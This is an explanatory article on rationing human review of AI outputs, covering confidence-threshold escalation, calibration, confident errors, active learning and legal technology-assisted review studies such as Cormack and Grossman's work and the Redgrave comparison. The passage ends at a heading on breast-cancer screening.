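# Scaling human review of AI outputs: tiered review, active learning and shared review

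## Why review has to be rationed

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as a translated contract, a verdict on a social media post or a block of code, and corrects or rejects it if it is wrong. Organisations use it where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can eliminate them entirely. Reviewing large quantities of output is difficult because a model can write in seconds what a person needs minutes to check.

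Organisations ration review in three main ways. In tiered review, they sort outputs by the level of human attention each will get: none, a spot check, one reviewer, several reviewers or an expert. In active learning, they let a model pick the items that people label. In shared review, they spread the judging over many people.

### The staffing arithmetic

Suppose a company's system produces 100,000 outputs a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 3,333 hours a day. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs about 556 reviewers. If software flags 5% of the outputs for review and releases the rest unread, the work falls to about 167 hours a day, which 28 reviewers can do.

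Sending an output from a cheaper tier to a more expensive one is called escalation. The usual trigger is a confidence threshold: the model attaches a score to each output, and outputs that score below a set value go to a person. Amazon's cloud division has sold this as a service. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* gives the example of scanned mortgage applications, where a bad scan or poor handwriting can make a human check necessary. (AWS closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026.)

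Twenty-eight is a minimum that holds only if work arrives evenly through the day and errors that get past the reviewers never come back. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, dropped both assumptions in a mathematical model of a team's queue. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI assistance it takes half an hour of review, plus a 15% chance that an error escapes and returns later as a long repair job. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but tasks can wait longer in the queue because each repair delays everything behind it. AI assistance shortens the wait only if the team would be busy at least about 76% of the time working by hand. The result is theoretical, with no field data behind it, but it is a reason to distrust staffing plans based on average minutes per item.

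Better models do not necessarily reduce the review workload either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI-written material institutions admit to review, points out that higher accuracy lowers the error rate but can raise the volume of output. In its example, halving the error rate while doubling the output leaves the number of errors unchanged and doubles the amount to read.

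### What 28 reviewers catch

Suppose that 1% of the outputs, or 1,000 a day, are wrong, and that the 5,000 outputs the flag picks contain 800 of these errors. Reviewers correct 85% of the errors in the outputs they check.

| | Outputs | Wrong | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 5,000 | 800 | 680 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 680 | 320 |

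Prevalence is the share of all items that are of the kind sought, which is 1% in this table. Precision is the share of selected items that are of that kind, here 16% (800 of 5,000). Recall is the share of sought items that the process finds. It is 80% for the flag alone but 68% for the flag and reviewers together, and only the combined figure describes what reaches users.

With the flag, 28 reviewers catch about 680 errors a day. If they read a random 5% of the outputs instead, they would see about 50 errors and catch 42 or 43. Reading every output would take 556 reviewers, who would catch 850 errors a day because they would also miss 15% of the errors in what they read. The extra 528 reviewers would add 170 catches a day, about one for every three of them, while the first 28 catch around 24 each.

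Precision depends heavily on prevalence, which is easy to overlook when a system improves. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which studies escalation from one model to another, breaks the number of escalations down into the share of errors that the screen detects, the share of acceptable items it escalates by mistake, and prevalence. The flag in the example fires on 80% of wrong outputs and about 4.2% of correct ones. If prevalence drops to 0.1%, the same flag still picks about 4,300 outputs a day, of which 80 are wrong. A reviewer sees one error in every 54 items, and long runs of correct items may well strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept what the machine suggests.

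### Why the misses are hard to count

The number of unflagged errors, 200, is known only because it is given in the example. A real company has to estimate it, and the standard method is an audit, in which people check a random sample of the outputs that nobody reviewed and scale up the result. AWS's service offers random sampling, alongside the confidence threshold, for this kind of ongoing audit.

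If 200 of the 95,000 unflagged outputs contain errors, auditors who read 500 of those outputs should expect to find about one error. If they find exactly one, scaling up gives an estimate of 190 missed errors, which is close to the true number only by luck. The exact 95% confidence interval for one error in 500 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or roughly 5 to 1,050 missed errors over 95,000 outputs. If the flag caught 800 errors, its recall could be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

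An audit that finds no errors provides little reassurance. If 200 errors remained among the outputs being audited, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about a third of the time, and a clean sample of that size is still compatible with nearly 700 missed errors. To estimate the number to within 25% either way, auditors would have to read about 22,000 outputs in a day, more than four times what the reviewers already read. Pooling daily samples of 500 would give the same precision in about two months, provided that neither the model nor its inputs change in that time. These figures also assume that auditors recognise every error they read, and if they miss 15%, the estimate will be too low.

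This interval limits every method of rationing review. It affects the stopping rules lawyers use to decide when they have read enough, and it is why statisticians have looked for ways to use a few human labels to correct plentiful machine grades.

### Which outputs are worth a reviewer's time

Reviewing an output pays if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is, L the loss that the correction avoids, and c the cost of the review.

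We can use invented prices to work out which outputs in the example are worth reviewing. A two-minute review at $30 an hour costs $1, reviewers correct 85% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $50. A review is then worth its cost if the output has more than about a 2.4% chance of being wrong. Flagged outputs have an average error rate of 16%, so reviewing one saves $6.80 on average. Unflagged outputs have an average error rate of 0.21%, so reviewing one saves 9 cents. Reviewing the unflagged outputs as well would be worthwhile, on average, only if an error cost more than about $560.

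When the number of reviewers is fixed, they can rank outputs by p × d × L divided by c and work down the list until the hours run out. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested how much d and L matter. They built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers only by the risk of error. The other also considered how readily the available evidence allowed a correction and how serious that type of error was. Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, so they tied on the usual measure. But the risk-only queue held about 43 errors that the evidence was enough to correct, compared with about 102 in the other.

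No human reviewer took part, and the researchers' own rules determined what counted as repairable, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what would happen in a real office. Still, the results show that a queue that favours easy corrections can leave hard ones unreviewed. Despite its gain, the second queue left more error unreviewed when errors were weighted by severity. In the run that the paper breaks down by error type, it left unread every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence.

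L, the cost of an error, is usually the least certain number in the formula. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the content-moderation company Zefr, priced a wrong moderation decision by the customers the business would lose over it. On that basis, a review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, and it was best to send a decision to a person only when the model's estimated chance of being right was about 50% or lower. If they had also counted harm to the people in the posts, L would have been higher and more decisions would have gone to reviewers.

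The cost c also rises as the queue grows, because a minute spent on one draft delays every other task. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold of the same form as the rule above, which is the price of reviewer time divided by the product of how effectively review removes errors and the loss from an escaped error. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. Reviewers then let through unread a draft with a one-in-five chance of being wrong, which they would have checked before. Scrutiny therefore drops just when the drafts get worse, even though the reviewers in the model are responding sensibly to the backlog.

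### Chow's reject option

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading a smudged character as a decision under uncertainty, in which the machine could reject the character instead of naming it. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rejection rule and the general relation between a system's rejection rate and its error rate.

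*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should answer only when the probability of its preferred class exceeds 1 − c. When c is 0.2, it answers if that probability is above 0.8 and rejects otherwise. This is the review rule with d and L both set to 1. Chow's version counts only a fixed loss for each rejection, although a human reviewer still gets some of the rejected items wrong.

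Researchers now call this the reject option. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off that every such system faces between coverage, the share of items it handles alone, and accuracy on those items. A system can reach almost any level of accuracy if it leaves nearly all items to someone else.

### Calibration

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. The rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the outputs a model scores as 90% likely to be correct, 90% are correct. The common way to measure calibration, used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), is to group outputs by score, compare the average score in each group with the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger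 groups more weight. This requires only a score and a verdict for each output, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that language researchers regularly release models and methods without measuring calibration.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence and accuracy of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The gap varied with difficulty, so an engineer can't correct it by subtracting nine points everywhere. Most models were underconfident on easy reading and science questions. On the hardest version of a task that involved guessing a person's age at death, which required an answer within a year, stated confidence was 34.2% and accuracy was 9.6%. A confidence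 threshold tuned on ordinary material will therefore be wrong for hard material, where errors are more common.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. However, two of the 15 beat the human tester.

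Calibration is also not enough. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing what to review. A reviewer with limited hours needs a ranking in which wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open problems in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, so even on open problems they carried some information about which attempts would succeed.

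### Confident errors

A confidence threshold can work tolerably well. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a classifier that separates human-written peer reviews from AI-generated and AI-polished ones, averages a confidence of 0.91 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong. With the threshold at 0.80, it classifies 79% of the reviews without human help, with 94.7% accuracy. Out of 1,000 reviews, people would check 210, and about 42 wrong verdicts would go through unchecked.

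Those 42 are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs that scored high enough to pass. Raising the threshold catches some of them but gives reviewers more to read, and an error that scores as high as the correct answers around it will pass at any threshold that saves labour. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the general point that if a score has lost the distinctions between right and wrong answers, neither moving the threshold nor rescaling the score will recover them.

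How common such errors are depends on the model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three small open models about 6,100 questions on company filings, resampled each answer eight times and called an answer confident if all eight samples agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Suppose a firm accepted the confident answers and sent the rest to a person. With Qwen3-8B, people would read about 17% of the answers, and nearly two thirds of the errors would be in answers they never saw. With Llama-3.1-8B, they would miss only an eighth of the errors but would have to read about 65% of the answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the same trade-off for model judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. A judge that is rarely confident makes few confident errors, but people can accept few outputs unread.

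Unfamiliar input is one source of confident errors. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where an item lies near the boundary between two classes, from novelty, where it resembles nothing in the training data. Many classifiers learn only where the boundary is. They can give an ambiguous item a low confidence score, but they can't detect novelty, so a novel item far from the boundary can get a high score.

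Wang trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it writes, to choose which answers a person should review. With Qwen3-8B and enough reviewers for 20% of the answers, the classifier sent 45% of all errors to a person, compared with 37% when the model rated its own answers and 20% for a random choice, so more than half of the errors still went unreviewed. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and it lost accuracy when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another.

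### Letting a model choose what people label

A review decision concerns a single output, while active learning uses human labels to improve the model. People label a few items, the model retrains on those labels, and it then selects the next items for them to label. *Real-World Active Learning*, an older industry report from O'Reilly, describes a test in which a classifier sorted articles into baseball and hockey. The classifier reached about 80% accuracy with 20 labels on items selected this way, but needed 40 labels when items were chosen at random. The task is easy, and the figure comes from the head of a company that sold labelling services.

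Uncertainty sampling and relevance feedback are two kinds of active learning that select different items for review. Suppose a model has scored five emails for relevance to a lawsuit, at 0.97, 0.91, 0.52, 0.12 and 0.03, and a lawyer has time to read one before the model retrains. Uncertainty sampling picks the email at 0.52, the one the model is least sure about, because its label will help the model most in separating relevant emails from irrelevant ones. Relevance feedback picks the email at 0.97, the one most likely to be relevant. Its label may improve the model less, but the lawyer will probably have found a relevant email.

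Uncertainty sampling can fill the training data with cases unlike the bulk of the material, because uncertain items are often oddities. Picking from the top can leave the model with too few examples of poor items. O'Reilly reports that when a team at Yahoo! trained a search ranker only on labels for its own top results, the training data left out most of the web's poorer pages, and some completely irrelevant ones rose into the top ten. If the email scored at 0.03 is the one that decides the lawsuit, neither method will select it until something else changes its score, but a random sample might.

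Shared review adds reviewers rather than reducing the number of items to review. Several people label the same output, or more trusted reviewers judge the items on which others disagree. This works as long as people make different mistakes, but it fails when a wrong answer is plausible enough for many of them to choose it independently.

### What legal and medical review can teach

Lawyers sorting documents and radiologists reading mammograms were rationing expert attention long before language models existed. They too had a large pile, a small share of items that mattered, a score from a model, and too few experts. Their record is valuable because the misses are easier to find. The two sides in a lawsuit can argue over how many relevant documents a search missed, and researchers can test searches on collections that people have already judged. A cancer missed at screening tends to be found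 later, through symptoms or at the next round. A chatbot's wrong answer often goes undetected because the person who received it may believe it.

Recall measured in law or medicine probably overstates what the same allocation of review would achieve on AI outputs, for two reasons. First, a model that scores a mammogram did not produce it, but when a language model scores its own answer, the fault that caused an error can also raise the score. Second, a legal collection changes little while lawyers review it, but a company may replace its model several times a year, and each replacement puts the old threshold and audit in doubt.

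## Legal document review

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents on a given subject, and the other side must make a reasonable search and hand over what it finds. A large company may hold hundreds of thousands of emails and files, of which perhaps one in a hundred is relevant to the request, or "responsive", as lawyers call it.

The task is to find nearly all of the relevant documents without reading everything. Lawyers traditionally ran a keyword search and read every hit, which is slow and misses many relevant documents. In one test case from the experiment described below, a search of 723,537 documents for "pre-pay" or "swap" found only 44% of the relevant ones. A team would have had to read about 28,000 documents to find those, because fewer than 4% of the hits were relevant.

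In technology-assisted review, a model ranks the documents and people read from the top. It learns the ranking from documents that reviewers have already marked relevant or irrelevant. The main methods differ in how they choose those training documents, which greatly affects how much people read.

### Continuous active learning and its rivals

Continuous active learning works as follows:

1. A lawyer runs a keyword search, and reviewers label some of the hits as relevant or irrelevant. This first batch is the seed set.
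2. A learning algorithm trains on the labels.
3. The trained model scores every document that nobody has read yet.
4. Reviewers read and label the batch with the highest scores.
5. The model retrains on all the labels so far, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the team decides it has found enough.

Step 4 is relevance feedback, so the documents that train the model are also the ones the team is looking for. Each version of the model only has to pick the next batch before a new version replaces it, so no version has to be good at sorting the whole collection.

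Simple active learning can begin with the same seed set, but then uses uncertainty sampling, so reviewers label the documents the model classifies with the least confidence. Training ends when further labels no longer seem worth their cost, a point the industry calls stabilisation. The model then ranks the collection one last time and reviewers read down the list.

In simple passive learning, a lawyer picks the training documents or software draws them at random, without input from the model. Once the model has trained on enough of them, it ranks the collection. Vendors have sold both simple methods as "predictive coding".

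### The 2014 experiment

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared the three methods on eight review tasks. Four came from the 2009 round of TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US government's standards institute. These four used the same 723,537 documents, and their requests covered subjects from prepaid commodity deals to fantasy football. The other four came from real legal matters, each with about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. Prevalence ranged from 0.25% to 3.92%.

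The experiment used simulated reviewers. Whenever a method called for a label, the software looked up a reviewer's decision from an earlier review of the same documents. Many of those decisions were wrong. In matter 201, the request about prepaid deals, the simulated reviewer recognised 84% of the relevant documents. In matter A, only 31% of the documents that the reviewer marked relevant were relevant. The researchers measured recall against a second, more careful set of judgments. For the TREC matters, those judgments covered a sample, which the researchers weighted to represent the whole collection.

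All three methods used the same simple learning software, without tuning it for any task, and worked in batches of 1,000 documents. The software split the first 30,000 bytes of each document into overlapping four-byte strings and recorded which of about a million possible features were present. A standard classifier then learned from those features.

The table shows how many thousand documents reviewers had to read before they had seen 75% of the relevant ones. The last column shows the better result from two versions of passive learning that drew some or all of their training documents from a keyword search.

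| Matter | Collection (thousands) | Relevant | Continuous | Simple active, best setting | Passive, random, best setting | Passive, keywords, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 724 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 | 36 |
| 202 | 724 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 | 20 |
| 203 | 724 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 | 16 |
| 207 | 724 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 | 16 |
| A | 1,118 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 | 66 |
| B | 409 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
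| C | 294 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 406 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 | 28 |

In matter 201, reviewers had to read about 6,000 documents with continuous active learning and 56,000 with passive learning that used random training documents. At two minutes a document, review would take about 200 hours with the first method and nearly 1,900 with the second. Almost a third of the 6,000 documents were relevant, compared with one in 295 in the whole collection.

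The figures for the two simple methods make them look better than they would be in practice. Their results depend on how many documents the team labels before it stops training. The researchers tried every training size and reported the best result, but a real team would have to guess. In matter 201, simple active learning needed 7,000 documents if training stopped at 5,000 labels, but 237,000 if it stopped at 2,000. Passive learning needed 164,000 if training stopped at 8,000. The near-tie between the two active methods in the table would therefore hold only for a team that guessed the best training size. The practical advantage of continuous active learning is that the team doesn't have to choose when to stop training.

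Cormack and Grossman had an interest in the outcome. The author note to an article by Grossman and Cormack (2021) credits them with inventing continuous active learning and marks the name as a registered trademark. They gave the rival methods the benefit of hindsight and published their test software so others could check the results. But the widest gaps come from comparing their method with the weakest version of passive learning, which trains on random documents. When keywords helped select the training documents, passive learning needed 16,000 documents in matter 203 instead of 99,000. Continuous active learning still won in all eight matters, by a factor of about 1.5 to 6.

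A team shouldn't expect to hand over 75% of the relevant documents after this much reading, for two reasons. First, the experiment counted a relevant document as found once it reached a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer recognised it as relevant. If reviewers recognise only 84% of the relevant documents they see, as in matter 201, the team would hand over 63% of the relevant documents. Second, in the four real legal matters, only the documents that the original teams had handed over counted as relevant. Any relevant documents those teams missed counted as irrelevant, so recall against the true total may have been lower.

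Finding the remaining quarter also takes a lot of reviewing. The yield of continuous active learning was high until recall reached about 70%, then fell noticeably, and was low from 80% onwards. By then reviewers have found the easy documents, and the relevant ones that remain differ from those the model has learned from.

### Random seeds and blind spots

Cormack and Grossman found that starting continuous active learning from 1,000 random documents, rather than from keyword hits, made little difference in most matters. But in matter 203, a request about financial forecasts, reviewers starting from random documents had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. The test addressed a claim by some lawyers and vendors that training documents must be random, because a model trained on keyword hits would learn to find only documents like those hits.

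The random seed set contained only two relevant documents, too few for the model to learn what to look for. That number was to be expected, since at a prevalence of 0.25% a random thousand contains two or three on average. The keyword search for the same matter was crude, with only 3.4% of its hits relevant, but that still gives about 34 relevant documents in a thousand. The model trained from the random seed did worse than reading the collection in random order, which would have reached 75% recall after about 543,000 documents. Matter 201 needed only 6,000 with either kind of seed, although a random thousand there contains just three or four relevant documents on average. When relevant documents are rare, a very small difference in the seed set can therefore decide whether the model succeeds.

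Random training can also create the blind spots that its supporters fear. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 10,000 emails and 1,000 spreadsheets are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about 1,000 emails, ten of them relevant, and about 100 spreadsheets, with an average of one relevant. There is about a 37% chance that the sample would contain no relevant spreadsheets, in which case the model could learn to classify all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

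A lawyer can correct for this by deliberately searching for relevant spreadsheets. Cormack and Grossman also doubt that such a bias could survive continuous active learning, since reviewers keep reading until they run out of obvious documents and the model keeps retraining. That is plausible if a few relevant spreadsheets share some wording with the relevant emails. But their argument is weaker for a group of documents that resembles nothing in the seed set, and the experiment didn't measure which kinds of document were still missing at 75% recall.

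### When to stop

With continuous active learning, a team doesn't have to decide when to stop training, but it still has to decide when to stop reading. Under the passages of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that Cormack and Grossman quote, this depends on whether the burden of further search outweighs its likely benefit, given the amount in dispute and the importance of the issues. The passages don't specify a percentage, but teams often aim for a fixed recall, such as 70% or 75%, so they need to know how many relevant documents they haven't seen.

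The direct way to measure recall is to have someone read a random sample of the whole collection. If the sample contains 73 relevant documents and the review found 47 of them, estimated recall is 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 75%. That interval is wide, and when relevant documents are rare, even this much precision requires a large sample. In matter 201, a random sample would need about 21,500 documents to contain 73 relevant ones, more than three times as many as the team had read to reach 75% recall.

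Another rule requires less reviewing and uses a few relevant documents as targets. Reviewers read documents at random until they have found, say, five relevant ones, then run the ranked review until it has come across all five. If the five are a fair sample of the relevant documents, there is a 17% chance that the review stops short of 70% recall. With ten targets the chance falls to 3%, but in matter 201 reviewers would have to read about 2,950 random documents to find ten. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise relevant documents, since one they miss in the random sample can't become a target.

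Other stopping rules need no random sample. A "knee" rule stops the review when the rate of finding new relevant documents has dropped far enough below its early level. It assumes that the rate declines steadily, so it can stop too early if a second group of relevant documents uses different vocabulary and the review hasn't reached it yet. Another method fits a bell curve to the scores of the relevant documents found so far and uses it to estimate how many are missing. It assumes that the missing documents follow the same curve, which is hardest to check among low-scoring documents, where the missing ones would be.

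All of these rules treat relevant documents as equally useful. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, instead tried stopping once the documents read so far are enough to answer a question. They worked with medical research and asked, for example, whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of the people who have a disease. Each relevant study updates the estimated detection rate, and their better rule stops when the 95% confidence interval around the estimate lies entirely on one side of 75%. Across 135 such questions, it gave the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time, after finding 42% of the relevant studies. On a similar question about false alarms, it agreed 97% of the time after finding 31% of the relevant studies.

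The confidence rule's savings are less impressive next to the knee rule's. On detection rates, one version of the knee rule left just as much of the collection unread, about 75%, and agreed with the full evidence 98% of the time. But judged by whether the evidence could settle the question, the confidence rule stopped or continued appropriately for 80% of the questions, compared with 59% for the knee rule. The confidence rule assumes that the reader has one question with a clear threshold, that there are enough studies, and that errors in the estimate roughly follow a bell curve. Discovery rarely involves a single question like that, and the other side has asked for all the relevant documents, including those that repeat what earlier ones established.

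In a second paper, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, weigh the cost of reading against the cost of a wrong decision. Their rule is to read the next document if

ρ × V > c

where ρ is the chance that the document provides evidence that matters to the decision, V the value of knowing the right answer for certain, and c the cost of reading it. This resembles the rule for deciding whether a single AI output is worth a review, with the value of better information in place of the value of a corrected error.

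Suppose a patent adviser wants to know whether an earlier invention rules out a client's application, and she starts by putting the chance that one exists at 50%. She reads three documents that had a 40%, 20% and 10% chance of revealing the invention if it existed, and finds nothing. If it existed, the chance of finding nothing in all three would have been 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 43%, so her estimate falls to about 30%. She now leans towards filing. If filing when an earlier invention exists leaves the client £20,000 worse off than not filing, knowing for certain whether one exists is worth 30% of £20,000, or £6,000. The next document has a 1% chance of revealing the invention if there is one, or 0.3% overall. Under the rule, reading it is worth 0.3% of £6,000, or £18, so she stops if it costs £30 to read.

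In this example the rule stops too early because the formula counts her 30% belief twice, once in ρ and once in V. The document has a 0.3% chance of saving the client £20,000, so it is worth £60. The approach may still be useful despite this error. In Fletcher and Stevenson's tests on patent and medical searches, their rules generally produced more value than recall targets did, after subtracting reading costs, but the researchers chose the costs and payoffs in those tests.

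The rule also assumes a yes-or-no decision, a known cost per document, known payoffs and a reliable probability for each document. In a lawsuit, the side reading the documents pays for the review, but the other side suffers most of the harm from a missed document. A rule based on the reader's own payoffs would give that harm too little weight. Neither of the 2026 papers tested its rules on legal documents.

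### The Redgrave comparison

All the methods described so far learn from labels, whereas a generative tool works from written instructions. A lawyer describes what counts as relevant, and a language model reads each document and classifies it. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of the two approaches on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling summarised the study in *Results Are In*, a post on the blog of Relativity, which makes both tools.

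The request was deliberately hard. A document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioids or sales wasn't enough. One workflow used Relativity's generative tool, aiR for Review, and the other used its older active-learning tool with a team of 24 reviewers. The company that supplied the team says, in Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), that the reviewers didn't know they were part of a study.

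To score both workflows, a subject expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either workflow's results and marked 73 as relevant. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Generative tool | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Irrelevant documents included | 160 | 73 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
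| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

On these figures, the generative tool found more and needed 98% less human time. But the 18 hours don't include time spent checking its selections. Scaled up to the full collection, those selections come to about 10,000 documents, and the expert would have called roughly 7,200 of them irrelevant. If a client wanted a person to read each one before handing it over, that would take about 336 more hours at two minutes a document, which is still less than a third of the time the 24 reviewers took.

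The comparison also exposed a serious fault in a standard quality check. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the review team sampled the documents it had set aside and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant ones. The expert's random sample put the figure at 64%. The check couldn't detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected, because it measured the search and assumed the reviewers' decisions were correct. An audit has to draw its sample from everything the process rejected, including documents that reviewers rejected, and someone other than those reviewers has to judge it.

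### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

After Redgrave shared its data, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) argued that Redgrave's two recall figures aren't comparable. In the active-learning workflow, a document counted as relevant only if the tool selected it and a first-pass reviewer agreed. In the generative workflow, the tool's decision was final. Because the first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, the active-learning workflow could hardly have achieved recall much above 64%, however well the tool ranked documents.

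Cormack and Grossman therefore compared the tools with the reviewers' decisions applied to both, and again with the decisions applied to neither.

| Recall | Generative tool | Older active-learning tool |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 88%, no reviewers | 64%, with reviewers |
| Both with reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| Both without reviewers | 88% | 97.2% |

The middle row supports this well, because adding the same reviewers to the generative tool removes its advantage. The bottom row is less useful. The older tool had sent reviewers 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. Without the reviewers, a law firm would be handing over all of these documents to reach 97% recall, and over 90% of them would be irrelevant by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman say that this would probably cost too much to be proportionate.

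Their own alternative, published in 2016, is scalable continuous active learning, or S-CAL. Reviewers label only a sample. The software learns from it, estimates how many relevant documents the collection holds, and sets a score above which it accepts unread documents as relevant. In this comparison, it trained on 2,000 labels from the first-pass reviewers and excluded the expert's 1,000 documents. Averaged over 20 runs, it came close to the generative tool at both of that tool's usable settings, a strict one and the liberal one that produced the 88% figure. Converting the documents to numerical form took less than an hour, and training and scoring then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

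This is a striking result for 2,000 labels, about 4% of the collection, and it suggests that much of the 1,123 hours went on reading that wasn't needed to train a model. But at the review team's pace, the 2,000 labels for S-CAL would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours of a lawyer's time for the generative tool. Which method is cheaper depends on the two hourly rates and the price of the tool, and Relativity declined to give Cormack and Grossman the prices they needed to work that out.

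They also argue that S-CAL lets a team choose its own balance between recall and precision, because the software estimates both, while the generative tool offers only two settings. Fletcher and Stevenson's medical tests give some reason for caution, because two versions of S-CAL set to reach 70% recall found about 98% of the relevant studies on average. Overshooting the target is safer than falling short, but it means extra reading. The estimates may also be less precise than a team would like when there are few relevant documents.

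As in 2014, Cormack and Grossman were assessing a method they had developed, and this time they already knew the result they were testing it against. They also concede that the remaining differences between the tools are within sampling error. Their argument about the two tests follows from how Redgrave set up the comparison, so it doesn't depend on trusting Cormack and Grossman. The evidence for S-CAL comes from one matter with one team of reviewers, and needs independent testing. So does the evidence for the generative tool, particularly because the opioid litigation was widely reported and the tool may do worse on a dispute nobody has written about.

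### Recall according to whom?

The expert also disagreed with the first-pass reviewers in the other direction, rejecting 61% of the documents they had accepted. Researchers measure this kind of disagreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both people call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. The overlap between the expert and the reviewers was 0.32. Two people who each mark 100 documents as relevant would have the same overlap if they agreed on 49 of them, since 49 divided by 151 is 0.32.

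Such disagreement is normal. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. If the expert's standard had been closer to the reviewers', their workflow would have scored higher without finding any more documents. The generative tool followed one lawyer's instructions, so its recall also partly measures how closely that lawyer's understanding of the request matched the expert's. The tool's overlap with the expert was 0.42 in its strict setting and 0.28 in its liberal setting, compared with 0.36 for S-CAL. A team that chose a setting by recall alone would therefore pick the liberal one, which agreed with the expert least overall.

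S-CAL's overlap with the expert was slightly higher than that of the reviewers whose labels trained it. This can happen when the reviewers' mistakes are scattered, because no single mistake has much influence on what the model learns. But the model will learn a mistake that the reviewers make consistently. If they all misunderstand the request in the same way, they will also mark the model's resulting errors as correct when they audit it.

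Even a single expert is inconsistent enough to limit what a measurement can show. In another study that Cormack and Grossman cite, an archivist judged the same documents twice, and the overlap between his two sets of judgments was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the category. If he marked about the same number of documents each time, he repeated 75% to 89% of his earlier choices. A system that copied his first decisions perfectly would then have a recall of only 75% to 89% when measured against his second. In such a case, a reported recall of 95% would be hard to interpret, and a difference of a few points between two systems would mean very little.

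After the blind review, the researchers showed Redgrave's expert 151 documents that he had called irrelevant and the generative tool had called relevant, along with the tool's reasons. He, too, changed some of his decisions, moving ten documents to relevant and, according to Cameron, another six to borderline. Keeling treats the ten as relevant documents that the tool helped the expert find. Counting them raises the tool's recall slightly, to 74 out of 83, or 89%. The other workflow's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found.

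This second look could only help the tool, because the researchers didn't show the expert any arguments against the documents he had accepted. No second expert judged whether the ten changes were right. Cameron points out that the tool may have corrected the expert in some cases and merely persuaded him in others, which would be automation bias. He proposes repeating the exercise in both directions and having an independent expert decide which changes were improvements.

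## Breast-cancer screening

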